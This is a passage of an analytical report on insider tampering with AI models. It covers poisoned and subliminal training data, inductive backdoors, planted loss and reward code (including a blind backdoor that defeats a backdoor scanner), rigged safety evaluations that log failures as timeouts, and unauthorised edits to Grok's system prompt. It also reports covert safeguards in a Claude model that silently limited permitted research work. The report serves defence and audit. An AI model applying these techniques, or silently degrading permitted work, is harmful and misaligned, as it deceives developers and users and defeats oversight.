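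They also disagree about when the effect occurs. Much of the argument concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The "rank" limits how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they retrained all the weights. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained.

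So the effect looks weak when a developer retrains all the weights on a modest dataset. But transfer grew as Feng and colleagues added more unique examples, which suggests that a large enough dataset might produce the effect under full fine-tuning too.

A trained-in preference can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained one model to pick up a preference for wolves while its standard system prompt was present. Half of its answers mentioned wolves with that prompt in place, but 13% did without any system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. They take this as a sign that the effect is fragile, and it is for an attacker who wants reliable results. But the system prompt here works rather like an accidental trigger, so an evaluator who tests without it could miss the preference.

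In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more realistic training data and found that the planted behaviour survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

Subliminal learning hides a trait in unrelated data, but a reader can also miss what data will teach a model simply because models generalise beyond their examples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to match numbers with cities, using names such as Danzig, the German name for what is now Gdańsk in Poland. The data contained nothing nationalist, yet the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about imperial and Nazi-era history. Another model was trained on recipes. About 30% of the fish recipes contained a toxic ingredient, while the recipes for other food were harmless. The model then gave other kinds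 of dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea, so both the cue and the misbehaviour were broader than anything in the data. The researchers reproduced these effects in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

Betley and colleagues took this further in 2025 with what they call inductive backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne explain that the model works out both the trigger and the triggered behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. Suppose a dataset contains prompts labelled "Region: France" with answers that recommend French companies, prompts labelled "Region: Japan" with answers that recommend Japanese ones, and so on for twenty countries, not including Brazil. A model that infers the rule will favour Brazilian companies when it reads "Region: Brazil", but a reviewer who searches the data for Brazil will find nothing.

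The attacker needs the model to learn the intended rule, but it might learn a different one or none. Access again helps, because an insider with a copy of the model can fine-tune it privately, see what it learned and adjust the examples. An outsider who poisons web pages has to guess how an unreleased model will generalise. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether anyone could create a sophisticated hidden loyalty by poisoning pre-training data, partly because it may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

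### What inspection and records can catch

Inspection works best on crudely poisoned data. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents look nothing like ordinary prose, so a filter for improbable text could plausibly remove many of these documents, along with some harmless but unusual text. In post-training data, if a backdoor depends on a fixed phrase, that phrase usually appears in the examples, where a search for unusual repeated strings might find it.

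Subtler poison is now slightly easier to detect than when Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or phantom transfer. Feng and colleagues report follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the hidden preference by reading phantom-transfer data. Jürß and Liò look for the hidden preference across a whole dataset at once. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the embeddings of clean models' answers to the same prompts. They then average the differences and find the topic words closest to the result. For a dataset with a hidden bias towards Catholicism, those words include "spirituality" and "religion".

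With a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, a word related to the true bias appeared among the closest 20 in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Without the copy, these figures were 57% and 11%. A developer investigating its own staff might well have such a copy, since an insider would probably use one of the company's models and the company can keep clean copies. But the developer would still need to know which model wrote the data.

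But every answer in these test datasets came from the biased model. If only 250 answers out of 100,000 did, averaging would shrink the signal by a factor of 400. The method also identifies a topic but not whether the data is for or against it. And someone who knows that a dataset is biased still doesn't know which examples to delete.

Provenance records show where each item of training data came from, who added it and when, and which model wrote it if a person did not. The developer can keep these records in storage that nobody can overwrite, require a second person to approve changes, and compare the data used in a training run with the approved list. That comparison would reveal data added without approval, even if it looked harmless. Subliminal learning works best between models with the same origin, so the name of the model that wrote the data is a more useful warning than anything in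 the text.

These records don't show what the data trains a model to do. A member of the post-training team who adds poisoned examples as part of a normal assignment leaves a valid record. But that record carries their name, which gives investigators a place to start if the model later misbehaves.

Companies seem able to store all their training data, since 100 trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 400 terabytes. Saving the weights after every update would take far more space. With 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy is 10 terabytes, and 100,000 updates would fill a million terabytes. In a January 2026 note, Forethought nevertheless suspected that frontier companies were auditing finished models without tracking all their training data in a way that insiders couldn't tamper with.

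### Evidence from larger models

The pre-training experiments that Souly and colleagues called the largest of their kind used models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which a frontier model was pre-trained on poisoned data. The evidence on fine-tuning extends to somewhat larger models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which were among OpenAI's leading models at the time. But they had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model, so the result doesn't show whether the effect depends on LoRA. The evidence from open models comes from much smaller systems, and Nief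 and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

There is also one reported case outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on it. Users could exploit the planted text to bypass the model's safety training. The account they cite is partly Pliny's own. Nobody outside DeepSeek can retrain R1 without the text, so it is hard to tell how much the text contributed to the weakness. If the account is right, an outsider with no access to the company got text past a major developer's filters and into its model.

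## What can planted code do that planted data cannot?

Poisoned data has to sit in a dataset, where a reviewer might find it. Planted code can create the same poisoned data in memory while the model trains, without saving it to storage. An insider can also plant code in the software that tests a model or serves it to users. But code is readable, so a colleague who looks in the right place can see what it does.

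### Training, evaluation and serving code

Training code determines which text the model sees and how its weights change in response, so it shapes what the model learns. The ByteDance intern reportedly used planted code too, though only to disrupt training. A subtler programmer could plant code that teaches the model one extra thing while training appears normal.

Developers rely on evaluation code to judge a model, so code planted there can make the model look safer without changing it. Suppose a safety test sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model complies with 40, a failure rate of 4%. Test software often discards requests that time out. If a hidden function records 35 of the 40 failures as timeouts, the software reports 5 failures out of 965, or about 0.5%, and the company may release the model as a result. Someone who reruns the test with independently written software would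 find the discrepancy.

Serving code handles each user request. It assembles the prompt, chooses a machine to process it, picks the words of the answer from the model's probabilities and applies safety filters. It also has information that the model may never receive, such as the account number, so a hidden function could switch off a filter for one customer or send that customer's requests to a different set of weights. Code that checks the account number works every time, whereas a trigger planted in training data has to be something the model can read, and the model may respond to it only most of the time. An audit of the approved weights can't find the planted code because nothing is wrong with the weights.

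### A backdoor from clean data

In the classic demonstration of planted training code, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only the code that calculates the loss. They called the attack blind because they assumed an attacker who never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. An insider would usually see at least some of these, so the attack would be easier inside a company than it was in the experiments.

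For an input x with the correct answer y, the ordinary loss can be written L(θ(x), y), where θ is the model. The altered code calculates this first. It then makes a copy of the input in memory, adds the trigger to it to get x*, and pairs it with the answer that the attacker wants, y*. The training software receives a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,L(\theta(x), y) + \alpha_1\,L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$$

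Reducing this sum trains the model on both tasks. The stored data never changes, so every file still matches the approved list and a provenance check for unapproved examples would pass.

The difficulty for a blind attacker is choosing α₀ and α₁. If α₁ is too small the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large the model gets worse at its real job and someone notices. The right balance depends on data and a model that the attacker can't see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this by having the code work out the balance during training. It calculates the gradient of each loss, g₀ and g₁, and finds the weighted average of the two that has the smallest norm. If v is that average, geometry guarantees that

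$$g_0 \cdot v \ge \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad g_1 \cdot v \ge \lVert v \rVert^2$$

so, as long as v isn't zero, a small enough step against v reduces both losses. Neither task improves at the other's expense, at least for one small step. A fixed batch of poisoned data has no way to adjust itself like this.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a version of the language model RoBERTa with 82 million parameters to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The hidden task was to label any review positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for terrible films. The planted code overwrote a random part of some reviews with his name and marked them positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%, while the model labelled 98% of the test reviews containing the name as positive. The attacker doesn't need to alter the input later, because a negative review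 that happens to mention Ed Wood can set off the backdoor.

In image recognition, a single altered pixel made a model label a picture "hen" 99% of the time, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. Some of the other backdoors did more than force one answer. A model that read two-digit numbers learned to add the digits when it saw one mark and multiply them when it saw another, so that 73 became 10 or 21. This worked about 95% of the time, and the model still read unmarked numbers as well as before. A model for counting faces learned to identify four particular people, though with only 62% accuracy.

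Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested planted code and planted data against gradient shaping, a defence that limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds noise to the updates. The defence stopped an attacker who had poisoned 1% of the dataset, but the planted code still produced a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. Gradient shaping assumes that poisoned examples are rare, but the code added its extra loss to every batch.

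The code can also train the model to pass a particular inspection. Neural Cleanse, a tool for finding backdoors, searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same answer to every picture, and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a third loss that trained the model to resist such patches. The tool then found a larger patch in the backdoored model than in a clean one. The change lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a careful developer might notice. Insiders are well placed to use this method because they may know which inspections the company runs.

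These were small classifiers, while frontier models write text and act as agents. The principle still applies, because an update to the weights depends only on what reaches the model and how the software scores it. If code puts 250 poisoned documents into the batches, the model learns what it would have learned from the same documents on disk. So the results of the poisoning experiments also apply to planted code, including those that would discourage an attacker.

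### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning gives an insider another calculation to alter: the reward for each answer. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from the model they started with. In theory the best possible result of this training is a model whose probability of giving answer a to prompt q is

$$\pi(a \mid q) \propto \pi_0(a \mid q)\; e^{\,r(q,a)/\beta}$$

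where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. If a hidden function adds a bonus b to answers that recommend a certain company, the odds of such an answer rise by a factor of e^(b/β). With β at 0.1 and a bonus of 0.3, that factor is about 20. A model that would have recommended the company 5% of the time now does so about 51% of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum, so the shift would probably be smaller.

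If the function acts on only one prompt in a thousand, the average reward rises by at most 0.0003, and nobody would see that on a chart. The prompts are all genuine, and the model wrote every answer itself.

The method has a limitation that poisoned data doesn't. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. It would be a poor way to teach a model to respond to a meaningless phrase with a password it has never seen, because the model would never produce the password and receive the bonus, whereas a poisoned example can contain the password. Teaching a model to favour one company or politician is much easier, since most models will occasionally do so already.

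### Reviewing and testing the code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular open-source machine learning libraries and found that the automated tests checked the shape of the loss (whether it was one number or a list, for example) but not whether its value was right. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, adds that this code is hard to audit and test in practice. Results on GPUs also vary slightly from run to run, which makes an exact test awkward to write. A developer could still recalculate the loss on a sample of batches with separately written code and investigate any difference too large to be rounding error.

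Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a stricter check based on the computational graph, which records every operation used to calculate a model's loss and how those operations connect. Their attack adds branches to this graph because it has to run the model an extra time on the altered inputs. An expert can inspect and sign the correct graph, and the software can compare it with the graph it builds at each training step. The software has to check every step because an attack that runs in only some of them can still work.

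They assume that the attacker can edit only the loss calculation. An engineer who can also edit the checking software could disable the check. The check also wouldn't catch a changed reward, because that only passes a different number through the same graph.

### How two pieces of covert code came to light

Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote the software for the computers it supplied to US state lotteries to draw their winning numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what investigators found on three of the machines. Tipton pleaded guilty the following year.

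A modified file replaced the random numbers with predictable ones after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that fell on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. It then calculated the winning numbers from facts Tipton could know in advance, such as the name of the machine and how many numbers the game drew. Wisconsin's Megabucks game had about 314 draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010, and the complaint lists four that met the conditions. Even on those four evenings, the numbers would have looked random to anyone who didn't run the draw twice.

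An outside check didn't help, because the file on the machines was not the one the association had submitted for verification. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Lottery Machines* (2016) also stresses that someone had apparently altered the software after the security audit. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had boasted of making a file with the same size and checksum (a simple kind of hash) as the legitimate one. This account is second-hand but plausible, since a simple checksum is much easier to match than a modern cryptographic hash.

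A winning ticket led investigators to Tipton. Rhodes had collected a Wisconsin jackpot in 2008 without exposing the scheme. Later, a ticket for a $16.5 million Iowa jackpot went unclaimed for almost a year, until a lawyer for a trust handed it in hours before the deadline. The trust then withdrew the claim, and Iowa began investigating in 2012, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Jackpot-fixing investigation expands to more state lotteries*. The case had gone cold by October 2014, when investigators released a video of a man buying the ticket. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that a lottery employee identified him as Tipton within a week.

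Investigators found the code only after that. They recovered an old Wisconsin machine that still had it, and it later turned up on machines in Indiana and Arkansas, according to FOX6's *Ex-worker accused of rigging lottery pleads guilty to theft*. A consultant recreated the conditions of the four Wisconsin draws and got the same winning numbers. He reported this in January 2016, eight years after the first draw.

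Tipton had to involve other people and fill in forms to collect his winnings. Someone who made a chatbot slightly more favorable to a politician would not have to take these steps, because there would be no winnings to collect.

The second case came to light in about a month, without anyone having to make a claim. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. Two versions released through its developers' official channel, in late February and on 9 March 2024, contained a backdoor into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant machines. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described finding it after he noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time on a test version of Debian, a Linux system, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. A failed login that used to take 0.299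 seconds now took 0.807.

Whoever wrote the backdoor tried to hide it. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but a script needed to activate it was only in the packaged releases that people download. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that looking at the repository therefore revealed nothing amiss. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools. After the memory errors drew attention, the second release included changes meant to remove them. Freund thought the person who committed the files was probably involved, though he couldn't rule out that someone had taken over their computer.

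Freund caught it because the code spent half a second searching through memory at each login. Similar side effects can expose a blind backdoor. A backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, which calculates the answer, so a normal training step takes about as long as three forward passes. The full attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes, which would make each step 2.7 times as long and be obvious on a frontier run. If the code acts on one batch in ten, training slows by about 17%, which would still cost $200,000 a day on the 20,000-GPU run in the earlier example. At one batch in a thousand, the slowdown is 0.17%, less than many harmless changes would cause. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that to notice a slowdown, a developer also has to know how long training should take, and nobody knows exactly for a new model on new hardware.

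### Code that isn't in the source

The XZ backdoor got past people who read the repository because the released package contained something the repository did not. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a more thorough version of this problem forty years earlier. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions a machine runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he planted a bug in a compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. The login program's source would look normal, though anyone who read the compiler's source would see the planted code.

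So he added a second bug. A compiler is itself a program, and an existing compiler translates the source of the next one. The second bug detected the compiler's own source and inserted both bugs into the translated version. Thompson could then delete both bugs from the source. Each new compiler would still contain them, because the old one put them there, and the login program would still accept his password.

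A reviewer can learn what a program will do from its source code only if nobody has tampered with the tools that process it. A frontier developer relies on compilers, drivers and libraries that few of its staff have read. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect someone from code they didn't entirely create themselves. This is a little too strong, since a developer can compile the source with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that describes a countermeasure.

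### Three accidental bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. The bugs were accidental, but they give some idea of how long a deliberate change to serving code might last.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that could handle much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send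 a user's later messages to the same server. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer. Anthropic found the cause and undid the change on 2 September.

The third bug, which was in the compiler, also dates from 25 or 26 August. When Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each word of an answer, it removed an old workaround that had been hiding a fault in the compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. For certain combinations of settings, the system could then drop the most probable word from consideration. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September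 and for another on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, to be safe. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's code could have missed the fault, much as in Thompson's argument, though here nobody had put it there on purpose.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and taken steps against each.

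Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. Chance moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points between sets of questions. If 0.8% of the questions go to a faulty server and the model gets all of those wrong, the score falls by only about 0.6 points. Even if 16% are misrouted and accuracy on those drops from 80% to 70%, the overall score falls by only 1.6 points.

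The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Deliberate tampering could last longer than these bugs did. Anthropic's many users complained because their answers were visibly bad. A function that affected one account, or made answers subtly biased but still fluent, would produce few or no complaints. On the other hand, Anthropic's engineers were looking for a mistake in complicated systems and had no reason to suspect malice. Investigators who suspected a colleague could start with that person's changes, and a function that singles out one account is hard to explain as a mistake once someone reads it.

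### Reverting code and repairing a model

Developers keep their code in version control, software that records each change, who made it and when. Once staff find a bad change, they can restore the previous version in minutes. This usually fixes a problem in serving code, as it did for two of Anthropic's bugs, because the change never altered the model's weights, but it doesn't correct the answers users have already received.

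Evaluation code is nearly as easy to fix. Staff restore it and rerun the tests on the saved model. Decisions based on the false results are harder to deal with. The company may already have released the model, or kept one checkpoint and deleted a better one because of the false scores.

Restoring the original training code, however, doesn't fix a model that has already trained on the altered version. The film-review model would still praise Ed Wood after someone deleted the extra loss, because the preference is already in its weights. Staff can at least use version control to find when the change went in, and checkpoints from before that date can't contain its effects. If an engineer added the code on day 30 of a 90-day run and colleagues discovered it at the end, reverting the code would cost almost nothing, but repeating the last 60 days at $1.2 million a day would cost $72 million.

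Staff may be able to avoid some retraining by working out when the planted code began to act. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code could stay inactive until the loss had nearly stopped falling, which saved computing time and made the attack less noticeable. The delay would also leave most of the earlier checkpoints clean. If the planted code affected only reinforcement learning, the developer could keep the pre-trained model and repeat just the later stages.

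Planted code takes much more work to clean up when it is in a shared library. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* ranks code poisoning as the kind of backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because many teams build on the same low-level code. Reverting the change fixes the library for everyone, but each team then has to check every model it trained while the bad version was in use.

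Version control also helps only if the machines run the code it contains. The lottery machines in Wisconsin ran a file that the association had never submitted for checking, and the XZ releases contained a script that wasn't in the repository. A developer can guard against this by building its software from the recorded source on a separate machine and comparing the result with what is running.

A tampered model may also affect the next one, because developers use existing models to write training data, grade answers and produce code. Through subliminal learning, part of the original behaviour could return even after a developer removes the planted code and trains a successor with clean software, if the old model wrote the training data. Nobody has shown this happening with a blind backdoor in a frontier model, and a narrow backdoor might well fade in the successor. Even so, staff who find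 planted training code need to list the affected models and every dataset those models helped to make.

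## What happens when someone edits a deployed prompt or configuration?

Someone who edits a deployed chatbot's system prompt can change its answers to everyone within minutes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says this happened twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on his social network X. Both times, users noticed before the company explained what had happened.

### How one sentence reaches every conversation

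A language model doesn't carry anything over from one request to the next. Each time a user sends a message, the serving software assembles a text for the model to continue, starting with the system prompt and followed by the whole conversation so far. If s is the system prompt, c the conversation and θ the weights, the model draws its answer a from the probabilities

$$P(a \mid s, c;\, \theta)$$

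A prompt edit changes the system prompt s, while retraining changes the model's weights θ and can take weeks on thousands of chips. The software normally adds the current version of s to every request, so an edit can affect even a conversation that is already under way. The model responds to the new text because developers train their models to follow the system prompt.

Editing a prompt is also imprecise, because the same sentence comes before a question about baseball and a question about immigration, and the model may apply it to both. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output very fast with no regard for the rest of the system, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

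The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test by the newspaper of how far such edits can shift a model's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt of 16 May 2025, but it named the left when given the prompt of 6 July. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so a prompt can't override everything a model has learned.

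### The February and May edits

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk wasn't involved.

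Users found the line because xAI let them see the prompt, and Babuschkin said this showed the system was working. But by his account, one employee had been able to change the instructions for everyone without a colleague's approval.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The account began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that people got these replies when they asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or about a wrestling match or a baseball player's salary. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that a picture of a dog prompted such a reply. When users complained that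 an answer was off-topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern that day, and CNBC reproduced it.

The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement late on 15 May, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes in full. xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to add more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts on GitHub, and to set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed. The statement gives the time of the edit but not of its reversal.

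Nobody outside xAI has confirmed what the instruction said. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci text that it presented as the change to its prompt. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing 'white genocide' into conversations*, the alleged instruction applied "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the replies about baseball, but chatbots often make things up, including about their own prompts.

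On 15 May, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same edit. If that is right, the edit was still affecting some answers the day after its effects appeared to have stopped.

### The approved instructions of July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with Jewish people, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the line the same day. The company didn't blame a rogue employee this time, and Musk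 had advertised the update himself.

A few days later the company gave a different cause. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added some of its old instructions to the prompt. Staff ran experiments to find which instructions caused the trouble and identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, Grok was matching the tone of extremists. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer who read only the last two might have approved them.

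xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the code update, according to a repost of the full statement, *Groks instructies*. Staff had first seen bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before they disabled it, less than two months after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. The statement also says that xAI tests the bot's prompt on a range of X users' personas before release. Those tests evidently didn't prevent the later code change from producing a harmful combination.

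The line from that weekend and the old instructions, both written by xAI, may each have contributed. On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt permitting "politically incorrect" answers, which suggests it didn't consider the weekend line the main cause.

An authorised change can therefore still do harm. The July instructions did more damage than the February edit, even though xAI had written them. The weekend update was public and authorised, so it wasn't an integrity attack, and the code change wasn't one either if it was the accident xAI described. A company that checks only whether someone followed the approval process can miss a harmful prompt that went through it.

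### Can outsiders tell who made an edit?

In May, xAI didn't name who made the change or directly say that it was an employee, though its promise to stop employees from bypassing review implies that it was. Gizmodo suspected Musk in *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The day before the edit, he had shared a post claiming that each of the white crosses lining a street in South Africa stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had told users that the crosses represented farmers of any race. Gizmodo admits that it has no proof, and that employees could have acted on their own to please him. The hour of the edit doesn't show whether Musk was involved, because he was about to land in Qatar, where it was early afternoon.

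When users asked, Grok's replies blamed "some rogue employee at xAI". These replies aren't evidence, since a chatbot can't identify who edited its prompt unless someone has given it that information.

The company's internal records could show whose account made the change and who approved it. In the Beijing deletion case, staff traced the command to one computer and prosecutors read the suspect's messages, but nobody has published comparable records from xAI. Even a complete log might not be enough, because it wouldn't show who asked for the edit. If an owner tells an engineer to skip the review, the company can truthfully say that the change broke its rules without saying who ordered it.

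### Why a narrower edit would last longer

The May edit lasted only hours because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. Someone who asks about baseball can tell that an answer about South Africa is strange without knowing the country's politics. The replies were also public, so strangers could compare them.

Suppose a bot writes N answers in a given period, an edit alters a fraction f of them, and a fraction q of the altered answers lead to a complaint. The expected number of complaints is

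$$R = N f q$$

Suppose the bot writes 100,000 answers an hour and the edit visibly spoils 5% of them. If one in a hundred of the spoiled answers draws a complaint, the company gets 50 complaints an hour, all about the same thing. Now suppose the edit applies only to 200 chosen accounts, each asking ten questions a day, and only to the one question in five that concerns a certain politician. That makes 400 altered answers a day. If the slant is subtle enough that only one in 10,000 draws a complaint, the company gets one complaint every 25 days, and it would look like an ordinary political disagreement. These figures are invented, but they show how much harder an edit is to notice when an insider limits it to relevant questions and a few people.

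The February edit was limited by topic, and users discovered it by reading the prompt. Publishing prompts can therefore expose a narrow edit that nobody would notice from the answers, but only if the company publishes the text it actually uses. In July, xAI blamed a line about offending people, but Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating that collection by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

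Other companies published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published its prompts and had committed to logging changes to them. However, its prompt updates didn't apply to its API, and the published prompts left out Claude's tool descriptions.

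Even automatically publishing the main prompt wouldn't reveal a sentence that code adds for particular accounts. Outsiders could open test accounts and compare the answers. If the edit affected one account in a thousand at random, 100 test accounts would have about a 10% chance of including an affected one, but they would have no chance if the insider had picked the targets by name. The developer is better placed to find the edit because it can log the complete instructions sent with each request and look for text that isn't on an approved list, allowing for parts that properly vary, such as the date. This check could also have caught the July accident if it had examined the assembled prompt and not just the stored file.

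Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an example of a hidden setting that affects only certain topics, though the company had authorised this one. Its safeguards limited the model's usefulness for some AI research and development. The company's description, quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, says that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work through methods such as modifying the prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". An update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made the safeguards visible by 11 June.

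Critics could object to the safeguards because Anthropic had disclosed that they existed, but an insider who copied the method wouldn't disclose it. Even with that disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have told whether a safeguard had weakened it or the model had failed.

### Routing and safety filters

Besides the prompt, an insider could change many other settings in a deployed system, including which model answers each request. In 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers. An insider could deliberately misroute requests, for instance by sending one customer's to a weaker model.

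Fable 5 also shows how much routing can matter. Its safeguards openly route some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those routed to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks went to the older model. The routed tasks may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of routing alone. Still, a company that saw only the overall score would find it hard to notice that another model had handled about 15% of the tasks.

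An insider can change what a safety filter blocks by editing one number, its threshold. The filter typically gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score above the threshold, say 0.5. Users would complain if an insider lowered the threshold to 0.1, because the filter would block many harmless requests, whereas raising it to 0.99 would let through dangerous requests from people with no reason to report the change. To catch this, staff can regularly send the live system a fixed set of requests that it ought to block. If the insider exempted only one account from the filter, the test would miss it unless the requests came from that account.

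Filters can also distort the measurements a company relies on. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when evaluators counted refusals as wrong answers, even though the model's weights were the same in both calculations. Someone who sees a score collapse therefore needs to check the filter settings before concluding that anyone has damaged the model.

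### Can users detect a substituted model?

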